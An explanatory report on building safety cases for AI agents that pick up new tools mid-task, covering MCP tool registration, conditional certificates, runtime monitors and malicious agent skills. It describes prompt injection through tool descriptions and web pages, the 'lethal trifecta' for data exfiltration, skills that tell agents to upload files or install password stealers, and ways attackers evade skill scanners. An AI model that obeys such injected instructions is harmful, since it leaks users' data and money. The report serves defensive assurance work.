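# Safety cases for AI agents that find new tools while they work

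## Safety cases and the problem of an open tool list

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually before a regulator or a board decides whether the system may operate. In recent years, researchers, governments and AI companies have started using the method for advanced AI.

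Some of the systems that safety cases are meant to cover are agents, which are language models run in a loop that choose actions, see the results and continue until a task is done. An agent acts mainly through tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a file editor, a payment service or a customer database. To argue that an agent is safe, a developer tends to start by listing its tools and asking what harm each could do. But many agents can now pick up new tools during a task, including tools that did not exist when the agent was approved. The developer then needs a safety argument that also holds for tools nobody has examined.

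### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this agent cannot send files outside the company". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result or a code review. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. The scope, or stated context, is the conditions under which that reasoning holds.

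Suppose a public library wants an agent to answer borrowers' questions. The agent has three tools: one searches the catalogue, one shows the logged-in borrower's loans, and one renews a loan.

- Claim: the agent discloses a borrower's records to somebody else in fewer than one session in a thousand.
- Argument: a disclosure needs a tool that fetches another person's records or a tool that sends data out of the session, and none of the three does either.
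- Evidence: a code review of the three tools, and 3,000 test sessions without a disclosure. If none of *n* independent trials fails, 3/*n* is roughly the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence, which here gives one in a thousand.
- Stated context: these three tools, this version of the model, and borrowers who have logged in.

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a separate reviewer examines it and a decision-maker then acts on it. Everyone presumes the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Their sketch for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) sets a much stricter objective than the library's, requiring a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The sketch also allows a margin for a year of expected improvement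 in prompting and in the software around the model, after which the developer has to write a new case. A tool that arrives after release is an improvement of that kind, but a margin sized for ordinary progress offers little protection against a single tool with an unusual effect.

### Where the method came from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators were moving from checking compliance with fixed rules to setting goals and leaving operators to argue how their plants met them. They did so because operators know their own plants best and detailed rules fall behind a fast-changing technology. Other British industries followed after their own disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment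 of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues report much the same, but add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. A safety case can also become a paper exercise that does little for safety, as a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

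By 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both shown interest in safety cases for their models. Early proposals mostly rely on inability arguments, which are arguments that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Habli and colleagues object that such work examines the model apart from any setting where people will use it. Their alternative, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument, has four parts. The ethics argument is about balancing safety against other principles, such as fairness and human autonomy. The system argument covers the hazards of the whole system that includes the model, and controls such as monitoring and human oversight. The other two arguments cover the models themselves, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models.

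Tools belong in the system argument because a new tool changes the system that the developer described, even though the model is the same and its test results may still be valid. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that when an outside company maintains a model, it can update the model without notice, so the owner of an application cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes. Nor can the owner freeze a tool that somebody else runs.

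### How an agent calls a tool

A language model produces text and runs nothing itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the usual sequence, and OpenAI's *Function calling* gives an equivalent one:

1. The application sends the model the user's request along with definitions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. The application runs the tool.
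4. The application sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

A tool's definition can be very short. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services, gives the example of a tool called "get_weather", which has a one-line description and a single input, a city name or postcode. The model never receives the code behind a tool, only the definition and whatever a call returns.

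After a model requests a tool call, the developer can inspect and refuse it before the tool runs, but this isn't possible for some tools. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives these calls only after they have finished.

Tool definitions and results both reach the model as text, so either can carry a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or tool description that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a certain address. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain in a March blog post that models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. A new tool can therefore affect an agent that never calls it, because the tool's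 description enters the conversation before any call.

### How a new tool arrives during a task

Tool registration is the step that makes a tool visible to an agent and lets the agent call it. It can happen mid-task in several ways, which differ in how much the developer can know beforehand.

A connected service can change the tools it offers. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the service is called a server, and the application that runs the agent is a client, which asks the server for its current list of tools. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows that list to change over time, and *Subscriptions*, a guide for Python developers, opens by stating that "a server's catalog is not fixed". The July 2026 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) no longer lets a server show different tools to different connections, although the list may still vary with the caller's credentials.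 If the server follows these rules, an inspector who holds the agent's credentials and asks at the same moment should see the same list as the agent, but that list may change by the following week.

An application may also learn late that a tool list has changed. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server notifies only clients that have asked to be told of a new list. Every list also carries a freshness time, during which a client may reuse its stored copy. The specification's example sets this at five minutes. Some clients may ignore the notices. *MCP*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports clients that did not act on them mid-session. A safety case should not assume that the application learns of a change before it matters.

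Catalogue search works similarly for the agent but can be quite different for the developer. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* lets a model search up to 10,000 tools and load only the few it needs, because models choose less accurately with more than 30 to 50 tools in view. The developer still supplies every definition with the request, so the list is long but closed, and a reviewer could in principle check all of it. OpenAI's *Tool search* offers a similar option and a more open one, in which the application looks up tools during the task and may return some that were not in the original request. OpenAI advises developers who use the open option to validate the definitions and expose only trusted ones. Such validation checks the form of a tool's inputs but cannot establish what the tool does with them.

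Web pages are a newer source of tools. *WebMCP*, a draft interface from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, lets a website offer its own functions to an agent as tools. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced a public trial of it in June. With this interface, whoever runs the page that the agent happens to visit supplies the tools.

Finally, an agent can write a tool. The software-engineering agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with a limited set of tools, such as the ability to run shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. At each step it can issue a command or write a new script and use that as a tool from then on. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do from a list entry that allows any shell command, even though that entry formally covers every new script, since running a script is a shell command. The number of entries on a tool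 list is therefore a poor guide to the openness of the agent's action space, the set of all actions it can take.

Agents can write tools before a task instead of during it. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that diagnoses alarms in a fulfilment centre. A separate tool-making process drafts the tools, repairs them against labelled cases and gives them version numbers before deployment. In production, calling these ready-made tools cut the median response time by 42%. The agent still writes new code when no prepared tool is suitable.

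### What the evidence no longer covers

Write *A* for the set of actions on the approved list, *C* for the rest of the stated context and *ε* for the highest probability of harm that the decision-maker accepts. The claim before release is:

for every action *a* in *A*, P(harm | *a*, *C*) ≤ *ε*

At step *t* of a task, the agent can take any action in *A* ∪ *U*ₜ, where *U*ₜ contains the tools that have become available since approval. The agent is safe at that step only if the inequality holds for every action in this larger set, but the evidence covers only *A*. The new tools may well be harmless, but the developer has no bound for them.

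Adding a fourth tool also weakens the evidence about the original three. The library tested 3,000 sessions in which the agent had three tools to choose from. The model may use those tools differently when it also sees a fourth description, so the new sessions no longer belong to the population that the library sampled, and the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applies to any of them.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) represents an agent's surroundings as a finite-state machine and specifies which actions are permitted in each state. The resulting formal guarantee holds for any model, however it picks its actions, as long as every executed action is permitted. This is because the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whichever model takes it. A file system, for example, responds to "delete" in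 the same way whoever issues the command. A developer could therefore replace the model and keep the certificate. A new tool is harder to accommodate, because the analysis has no description of how the surroundings respond to it.

Three separate things can be wrong with a tool in *U*ₜ.

A newly found tool may be unknown, meaning that nobody has evidence about its effects (the changes or disclosures it causes outside itself). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume by default that it changes things, may do so destructively, and deals with the outside world. This caution is reasonable when the tool's effects are unknown, but the maintainers admit that many servers omit the hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Examining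 the tool can provide the missing evidence if there is time.

A tool's description may be false. A server can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, so the specification tells clients to distrust such hints unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust, and the answer was to let each client decide. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, includes the adoption of Trojan tools among the ways an agent's toolset can become more dangerous over time. A description can also be false because its author was careless or the code later changed. Reading it more closely does not help, because it comes from the party whose honesty or competence is in doubt.

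A tool may also be harmless alone but harmful in combination with others. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who controls any of that content can try to make the agent read the private data and send it out. The MCP maintainers mention a demonstration in which researchers used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. In the library, the tool that shows loans supplies private data. If the agent gains a tool that reads book reviews from the web and another that emails reading lists, it has all three parts of the trifecta, even though each tool may have passed its own review and work exactly as described.

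This last gap would remain even if every tool were known and honestly described, and it grows quickly with the number of tools. An agent with 20 tools that gains one more gains 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three. Adding up the risks of separate tools does not close the gap. If the chance of harm at each step is at most *ε* whatever the agent has done before, then the chance over *k* steps is at most *kε*, so fifty calls at one in a million each give at most one in 20,000. But tests of tools in isolation do not show that the limit holds whatever the agent has done before, and the harm in the lethal trifecta comes from combining tools.

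### Four ways to repair the argument

A developer who still wants to make a claim at run time can change the system or change the claim:

- Control what is admitted, typically with an allowlist, a list of permitted tools, sites or actions, with everything else refused.
- Watch each action with a runtime monitor, a component that inspects an agent's proposed or completed actions during operation and can block or flag them.
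- Limit what any action can reach by running the agent or its tools in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach.
- Make the argument conditional on stated assumptions about the tools and update it when one of them fails, as conditional certificates do for some machines that change after approval.

An allowlist reduces the set of available tools from *A* ∪ *U*ₜ to *A*, but it removes the flexibility that made an open list attractive. Combinations of tools within *A* still need to be addressed separately.

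When a safety case relies on a monitor, much of the burden of proof moves from the tools to the monitor, which has to recognise dangerous calls to tools it may not have encountered before. *CASEL* (2026) describes one design, a layer between the agent and the software that executes its calls. The layer scrutinises actions more closely when their consequences would be worse, and chooses how to intervene based on whether the action can be undone. For an unfamiliar tool, the information needed for both judgements may be missing or false.

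A sandbox lets a safety case make claims about effects instead of tools, such as that no tool the agent runs inside it can open a network connection. The MCP maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data. Harm is still possible inside the sandbox, and an agent that has to send emails or spend money must be allowed some actions that reach outside it.

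The conditional argument depends on noticing when its conditions fail. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes that organisations record the assumptions behind each security conclusion and measure "invalidation latency", in effect how long a conclusion stays in force after one of its assumptions fails. A stored tool list may count as fresh for five minutes, and an agent can make many calls in that time. There is little research on this problem. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern, and found 105 about behaviour and only 14 about whether a validation result stays valid over time.

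## Safety approval for machines that combine or change after release

A farmer can connect a hay baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another, and the baler can then control the tractor's speed and steering. Each manufacturer has assessed its own machine, but possibly nobody has assessed the two together. Manufacturers can test particular pairs in advance, but there are too many to test them all. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for vehicle convoys and fleets of cooperating robots.

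An agent that finds a new tool poses much the same problem as a machine that combines with others or changes after release. Engineers and regulators have developed three approaches for such machines: the machines can check each other's safety properties when they connect, operators can revise a safety case as data comes in, and a regulator can approve a range of changes before anyone makes them. All three rely on assumptions that often don't hold for third-party tools.

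### Certificates with conditions

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for machines that connect to each other after release. An ordinary certificate covers a known system in a known configuration, while a ConSert offers several guarantees, each with its own conditions. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument for each guarantee before release, and the machines check the conditions once they connect. This is a form of runtime certification, in which part of the approval happens while the system is in use.

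According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide to the method from a German research institute, a ConSert has four main parts:

- Guarantees are safety properties that the machine can offer to others.
- Demands are safety properties that it needs from other machines.
- Runtime evidence consists of conditions that the machine establishes for itself, such as a sensor reading or an operator's confirmation.
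- A logical formula for each guarantee combines demands and evidence using "and" and "or". The machine can give the guarantee only if the formula comes out true.

Two machines match when one guarantees what the other demands. Under Fraunhofer IESE's rules, both must concern the same type of service, and their values must fit. For example, if a robot arm demands that nearby vehicles move no faster than 2 metres per second, a vehicle that guarantees a maximum of 1.5 qualifies. A sensor with a range of 40 metres would not meet a demand for at least 50. A machine cannot join the group if any of its demands is unmet. These comparisons work only if all manufacturers use the same terms with the same meanings, which Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to define.

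### The tractor and the baler

The standard example involves a round baler, a tractor and a scanner that measures the row of cut hay ahead. The baler's software uses the scanner to choose the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is big enough, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. The certificate works as follows:

1. The baler's manufacturer analyses the hazards of the whole combination, because the example assumes an industry agreement that makes the supplier of the controlling software responsible for it. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while somebody is standing nearby.
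2. The manufacturer decides how dependable the protection against each hazard must be. Farm machinery has a scale of performance levels for this, on which d is stricter than c. The example requires d near homes, where bystanders are more likely, and c elsewhere.
3. The manufacturer cannot verify the protection in a tractor that it has never seen, so this becomes a demand on whatever tractor the farmer connects. The manufacturer also specifies evidence to collect in the field, such as a satellite position compared with a map.
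4. Safety experts check that each guarantee really follows from its conditions, and then issue the certificate.
5. The farmer connects the machines. Those that demand nothing from others evaluate their certificates first and pass on their guarantees. The baler's certificate comes last because it depends on the rest.
6. The baler operates under the best guarantee whose conditions hold.

A simplified version of the baler's certificate, leaving out the scanner, could have these three levels:

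| Guarantee | Conditions | Permitted operation |
|---|---|---|
| High | The tractor guarantees level d against starting by itself | Full automation anywhere |
| Medium | The tractor guarantees at least level c, and the machines are away from homes | Full automation in that area |
| Default | None | No automatic steering and no automatic start from a standstill |

Suppose the tractor guarantees level c. In a remote field, the baler qualifies for the medium guarantee and can use full automation. When the farmer moves to a field beside a playground, the position evidence changes and only the default guarantee remains. The farmer loses some functions but can keep working, and nobody had to analyse this pair of machines beforehand.

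The machines keep checking their conditions while they operate. Fraunhofer IESE's software takes a majority vote over recent readings, so a single faulty reading does not change the guarantee. With the three-reading window the institute used in its benchmark, a real change takes two readings to register.

Farm machinery already uses digital certificates. In *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an industry body, describes its certification scheme. A machine that passes the foundation's conformance test receives a certificate, and a second round of certification covers the final software version. When a farmer first connects two machines, each checks that the other's certificate is valid, and they exchange a shared key. They check the key at every start, and the implement can control the tractor only if the check succeeds. As AEF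 describes them, these checks establish that both machines have passed the test, but they don't calculate what the pair can safely do. Manufacturers alone remain responsible for the safety of their products.

### Revising a safety case with operating data

The conditions in a ConSert are either true or false, but confidence in a safety claim can also change gradually. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which connect the claims in a safety case to measurements from the running system, so that engineers revise the argument when the data no longer supports it.

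Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give an illustrative example of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. One safeguard switches off the camera-based system when necessary. It worked in 24 of 32 tests, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.75. It then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations, so the new estimate combines both sets of results:

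(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

Denney and Pai put this figure into a model of the whole system, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The probability that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises by about 49%, from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, but the event stays in the same "low" risk category. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the original figure. This exceeds the approved limit even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

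Denney and Pai call the gradual loosening of safeguards while nothing visibly goes wrong "practical drift". A company could drift this way by connecting its agent to one apparently harmless tool after another.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want confidence to fall at once when a system violates a safety threshold. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. The three add up to one. Suppose there have been *r* good observations and *s* bad ones. Add a constant *W*, usually 2, to their number and call the total *N*. Then:

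*b* = *r*/*N*, *d* = *s*/*N* and *u* = *W*/*N*

Uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate, and a larger *W* makes it shrink more slowly.

Their example is a program that detects traffic cones for a car. In tests before release it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives *b* = 0.956, *d* = 0.043 and *u* = 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty, because the test data may have flaws. During simulated driving, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time. It counts a violation whenever the program misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames would give *b* = 7/12, *d* = 3/12 and *u* = 2/12 for that window. The method uses each window to update the opinion about the original claim:

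ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the existing opinion about the claim and ω_SPI is the opinion from the latest window (SPI stands for safety performance indicator). The operation ⊕ pools the two, which reduces uncertainty. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ then moves belief in the claim into disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations.

The penalty matters most when a system has a long record. Simply adding three failures and seven successes to the original test counts would lower the success rate from 95.7% to 95.6%, which is unlikely to prompt anyone to act.

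Herd and Heinemann ran three scenarios. In one, repeated violations lowered belief and turned uncertainty into disbelief. In another, a stretch without violations gradually strengthened belief. In the third, a short drive at night produced too few observations to remove the uncertainty.

The monitor could count every missed cone because the simulator supplied the cones' true positions. A developer rarely has such a record of what a tool did. If a tool secretly copies a customer's file to a stranger, the call may look like a success, and confidence in the tool would rise. The method also assumes that windows are independent, but a tool's owner can let it behave well for a thousand calls and then change the code.

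A clean record justifies more confidence when somebody has also examined the system. In SRI's *assurance cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby describes a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system has no faults, and it has already handled *m* demands without failure. They can then be reasonably confident that it will handle the next 10*m*. Without that initial confidence, they can hardly expect it to handle another *m*. On this reasoning, fifty clean calls to an unreviewed tool would justify confidence in little more than fifty further calls, and the count would restart at zero with each new version.

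Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose reopening a claim when a monitor detects a broken assumption or when confidence in it drops below a threshold, such as 0.95. After a change to the system, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan new evidence according to its cost and the importance of the claim. An agent's software could treat a newly registered tool as such a change and, for example, suspend claims about disclosure while leaving unrelated claims in force.

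Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far worked out only the design-time stage in detail, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people, reports that dynamic safety cases are still rarely used in practice.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes together with the device. Congress added this option, the predetermined change control plan, to the law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

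A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Suppose a program finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The plan could not allow the program to start recommending surgery, because that would be a different intended use.

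A developer could write a similar plan for an agent's tools. The library from the previous section might pre-approve read-only tools for searching other libraries' catalogues, provided each new tool passes a set of tests. If the tests ran automatically, the agent could then adopt such a tool during a task. The plan would not cover kinds of tools that the library had not thought of.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes a comparable distinction for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before release and again after any "substantial modification", which is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in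 advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. Under the Act as adopted, most duties on high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Suppose an employer connects its recruitment agent to a tool that scores applicants' social media posts. If the provider had not planned for such a tool and its scores make the agent less accurate, this could well be a substantial modification. The employer might then take on the provider's legal duties, because the Act transfers them to whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system. A provider could hardly avoid such a transfer by listing "any tool the agent finds" as a pre-determined change, because the technical documentation has to describe these changes in detail, including how the system will continue to comply.

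Guidance written specifically for agents recommends continuing checks but is less exact about what would pass them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research, and two of the ten principles in its companion report on agents concern this problem.

Under the first, validated deployment, developers and deployers should match their tests and release criteria to the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its setting. Deployers should set conditions for expanding or restricting the agent's autonomy, and outside evaluators should test it in realistic, changing environments. Even after approval, the agent needs reassessment as it operates.

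The other principle, runtime assurance, is that an agent's actions and accumulated memory should continue to satisfy the properties its developer validated before release. Developers should protect the agent against poisoned skills (malicious add-ons that extend what it can do), check new information before it enters long-term memory, and keep checkpoints to restore an earlier state. Monitoring must not rely on the agent's own reports. The companion report also describes an Amazon Web Services scheme that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event, much as the baler falls back to its default guarantee. According to the report, however, testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life.

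### What a certificate for an agent's tool would need

ConSerts suit closed ecosystems, where participants follow common rules and engineers know in general terms how the machines can interact, even if they do not know which machines a customer will connect. Farm machinery fits this description reasonably well, but most third-party tools for agents do not.

The first difficulty is ensuring that safety claims about tools are honest. Independent experts are supposed to check a ConSert before anyone relies on it, but a tool's publisher usually writes the tool's description and safety hints without any outside check. A digital signature can show who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but the definition may still be false. A useful certificate needs an issuer who has examined the tool and has something to lose by certifying a bad one.

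Agents also lack a shared vocabulary of hazards. The Model Context Protocol's hints are a start, but they do not specify which records a tool sends out, who receives them or whether anyone can reverse the result. A read-only tool changes nothing, but it may still pass every search term to an advertiser. The baler's demand is much easier to check because farm machinery has a standard scale for grading protection against a named hazard.

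Finally, the possible changes to an agent are much harder to bound. A baler can control a known set of tractor functions, but a tool can do anything its code and permissions allow. The text it returns can also influence how the agent uses other tools. Fraunhofer IESE's method arranges machines in a graph without loops, so that each machine's guarantees depend only on those below it. But an agent works in a loop, and the result of any tool call can affect the input to any later one. A tool's certificate therefore needs conditions on what else has happened in the session.

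Most agents can wait for a safety check before using an unfamiliar tool, an advantage over cars approaching a crossroads, which cannot stop while software works out whether they can cooperate safely.

A tool certificate would have to contain at least the following:

- the exact version of the code and definition, who runs the tool, and when the certificate expires;
- the data that the tool can read, change or send, the possible recipients, and whether each effect is reversible;
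- the evidence for those limits, such as an independent code review or a summary of effects that software derives from the code;
- the demands on the agent and on its other tools;
- the conditions to check before each call, and what the agent may still do if one fails.

In the library example, the agent gained a tool that emails reading lists. The tool's certificate could guarantee that every message goes only to the logged-in borrower. Its demand would be that the library's login system supplies the address, so the model cannot choose it. The runtime evidence would be that the running code matches the certified version. The library can check this if it runs the tool on its own computers, but probably not if another company runs it. When all of this holds, an instruction hidden in a web page cannot make the agent use the tool to send a list of the borrower's loans to a stranger, but it could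 still make the agent email the borrower a fraudulent link.

The tool that fetches book reviews needs a certificate too, because it sends book titles to an outside website. If the agent looks up every book that a borrower has on loan, the website receives the whole list. The certificate could require that no search use information from loan records, but the library's software would then have to track where the agent got each title.

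## Plugins, skills and MCP servers: review, allowlists and pinned definitions

Few tools come with the kind of certificate described above, but a developer can have somebody review each tool and let the agent use only those that pass. How much this proves depends on what the reviewer can see and on what can change after the review.

### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and withdrew them in the spring of 2024. A plugin was a web service that ChatGPT could call, run by an outside developer on their own server. The developer also supplied a description for the model and specified which requests the service accepted. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store, and users chose which ones to switch on for a conversation. The model could choose among those plugins but could not add others.

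Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner audited OpenAI's plugin store for *LLM Platform Security* (2023). They worked out how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then looked for signs of each attack among the listed plugins. Some plugins prompted users to type server credentials into the chat. Others had descriptions that could steer the model outside the plugin's task. The researchers did not accuse the developers of malice, but their findings showed that a listing was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI also could not stop developers from changing the code on their servers after it approved a plugin.

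### Malicious skills in agent stores

A skill is a folder of instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent loads the instructions from SKILL.md and follows them with its own permissions, so a skill can do harm through code or plain English. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last step is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss this instruction.

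OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, gets its skills from a store called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old account could publish there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which Koi Security disclosed on 1 February. Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts so that the fakes ranked higher. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

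Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, according to *ASTELD* (2026). By 5 February, another team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677.

*Threat Report H1 2026* (July 2026), from the security company ESET, covers several skill repositories. Between March and May, the number of different skills ESET scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000, so the blocked share fell from 1% to roughly 0.3%. ESET also considered more than 25,000 skills suspicious. One contained a tool for rewriting itself, so a reviewer's approval would have covered only its first version.

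Counts of malicious skills depend heavily on how researchers treat duplicates and doubtful cases. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that most came from a few large campaigns. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from this set, which left 193 skills, and could confirm malicious intent in only 148 of them.

### What the reviews missed

ClawHub responded to the February attacks by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, and with its own ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the store until May and found five malicious skills that remained available:

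- Two skills for traders told the agent to complete a fake setup step, which installed password-stealing software. More than 300 skills in the original campaign had used the same trick, yet one of these two had a "Pass" from the store's automated audit.
- A skill called omnicogg had its malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip files of that size.
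- A financial adviser called money-radar fetched a list of products from its publisher's website before answering any question. The agent then recommended these products using links that earned the publisher a commission.
- A skill called letssendit made agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a token.

ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Money-radar is an especially difficult example for a safety case, because its publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill the store had scanned. Even a reviewer who read every line of the skill could not have known what it would recommend a week later.

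Yang and colleagues measured how often scanners make mistakes. They ran six scanners, four of which public stores use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some scanners apply fixed rules and others also ask a language model to judge the skill. A selection of the results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rule-based engine | 92.6% | 0% |
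| skill-scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 (not used by any store) | 7.0% | 6.3% |

These error rates and ESET's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a scanner reduces risk. Suppose that one skill in 300 is malicious and that a store uses skill-vetter. Out of 100,000 skills, it would block about 310 malicious ones and 6,300 harmless ones. It would pass about 93,400, including 23 malicious ones. A skill that passes would therefore have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being malicious, down from 1 in 300 before scanning. An agent that installed 20 of these skills would still have about a 1 in 200 chance of having at least one malicious skill. The true risk could be higher, because attackers can run a public scanner on their own skills and adjust them until they pass.

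Many of the mistakes were errors of judgement. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills 412 times across the tests, and in 324 of those cases it had detected the bad behaviour but classified it as harmless or irrelevant. One scanner also wrongly blocked a telephone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. To get both cases right, a scanner must determine what the skill is for and whether each action serves that purpose.

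Changing the model did not always improve results in this test, though better models will probably help. When GPT-5.4 replaced Qwen3.6, skill-vetter caught 95% of malicious skills instead of 93%, but its false alarms rose from 6% to 31%.

### How a client learns about tools in MCP

Skills are files, so a store can at least keep a copy of what it reviewed. Many tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) run on other people's servers, and the client knows them only through messages. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, the exchange goes as follows:

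1. The server declares that it offers tools and whether it will announce changes to its list.
2. The client sends a request called "tools/list". The server returns each tool's name, description and input format, along with any hints about its behaviour. Long lists arrive in pages.
3. A client that wants to hear about changes opens a stream with a "subscriptions/listen" request. The server must first confirm which kinds of notice it agrees to send.
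4. When the list changes, the server should send a notice called "notifications/tools/list_changed". The notice does not include the new list, so the client has to request it and work out what is different.

It is ordinary for a server to add tools while an agent is using it. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's guide for Python developers, a server has a tool called "enable_reports". When an agent calls this tool, the server adds a second one, "sprint_report", and notifies its subscribers.

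The notice in step 4 is only recommended, so a server can follow the protocol without sending one. Notices can also get lost when a connection breaks, because the July revision removed a feature for redelivering messages, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. A cautious client should therefore request the tool list again whenever it reconnects, even if no notice has arrived, and compare it with its stored copy. The specification recommends that servers return unchanged tools in the same order each time, which makes the comparison easier.

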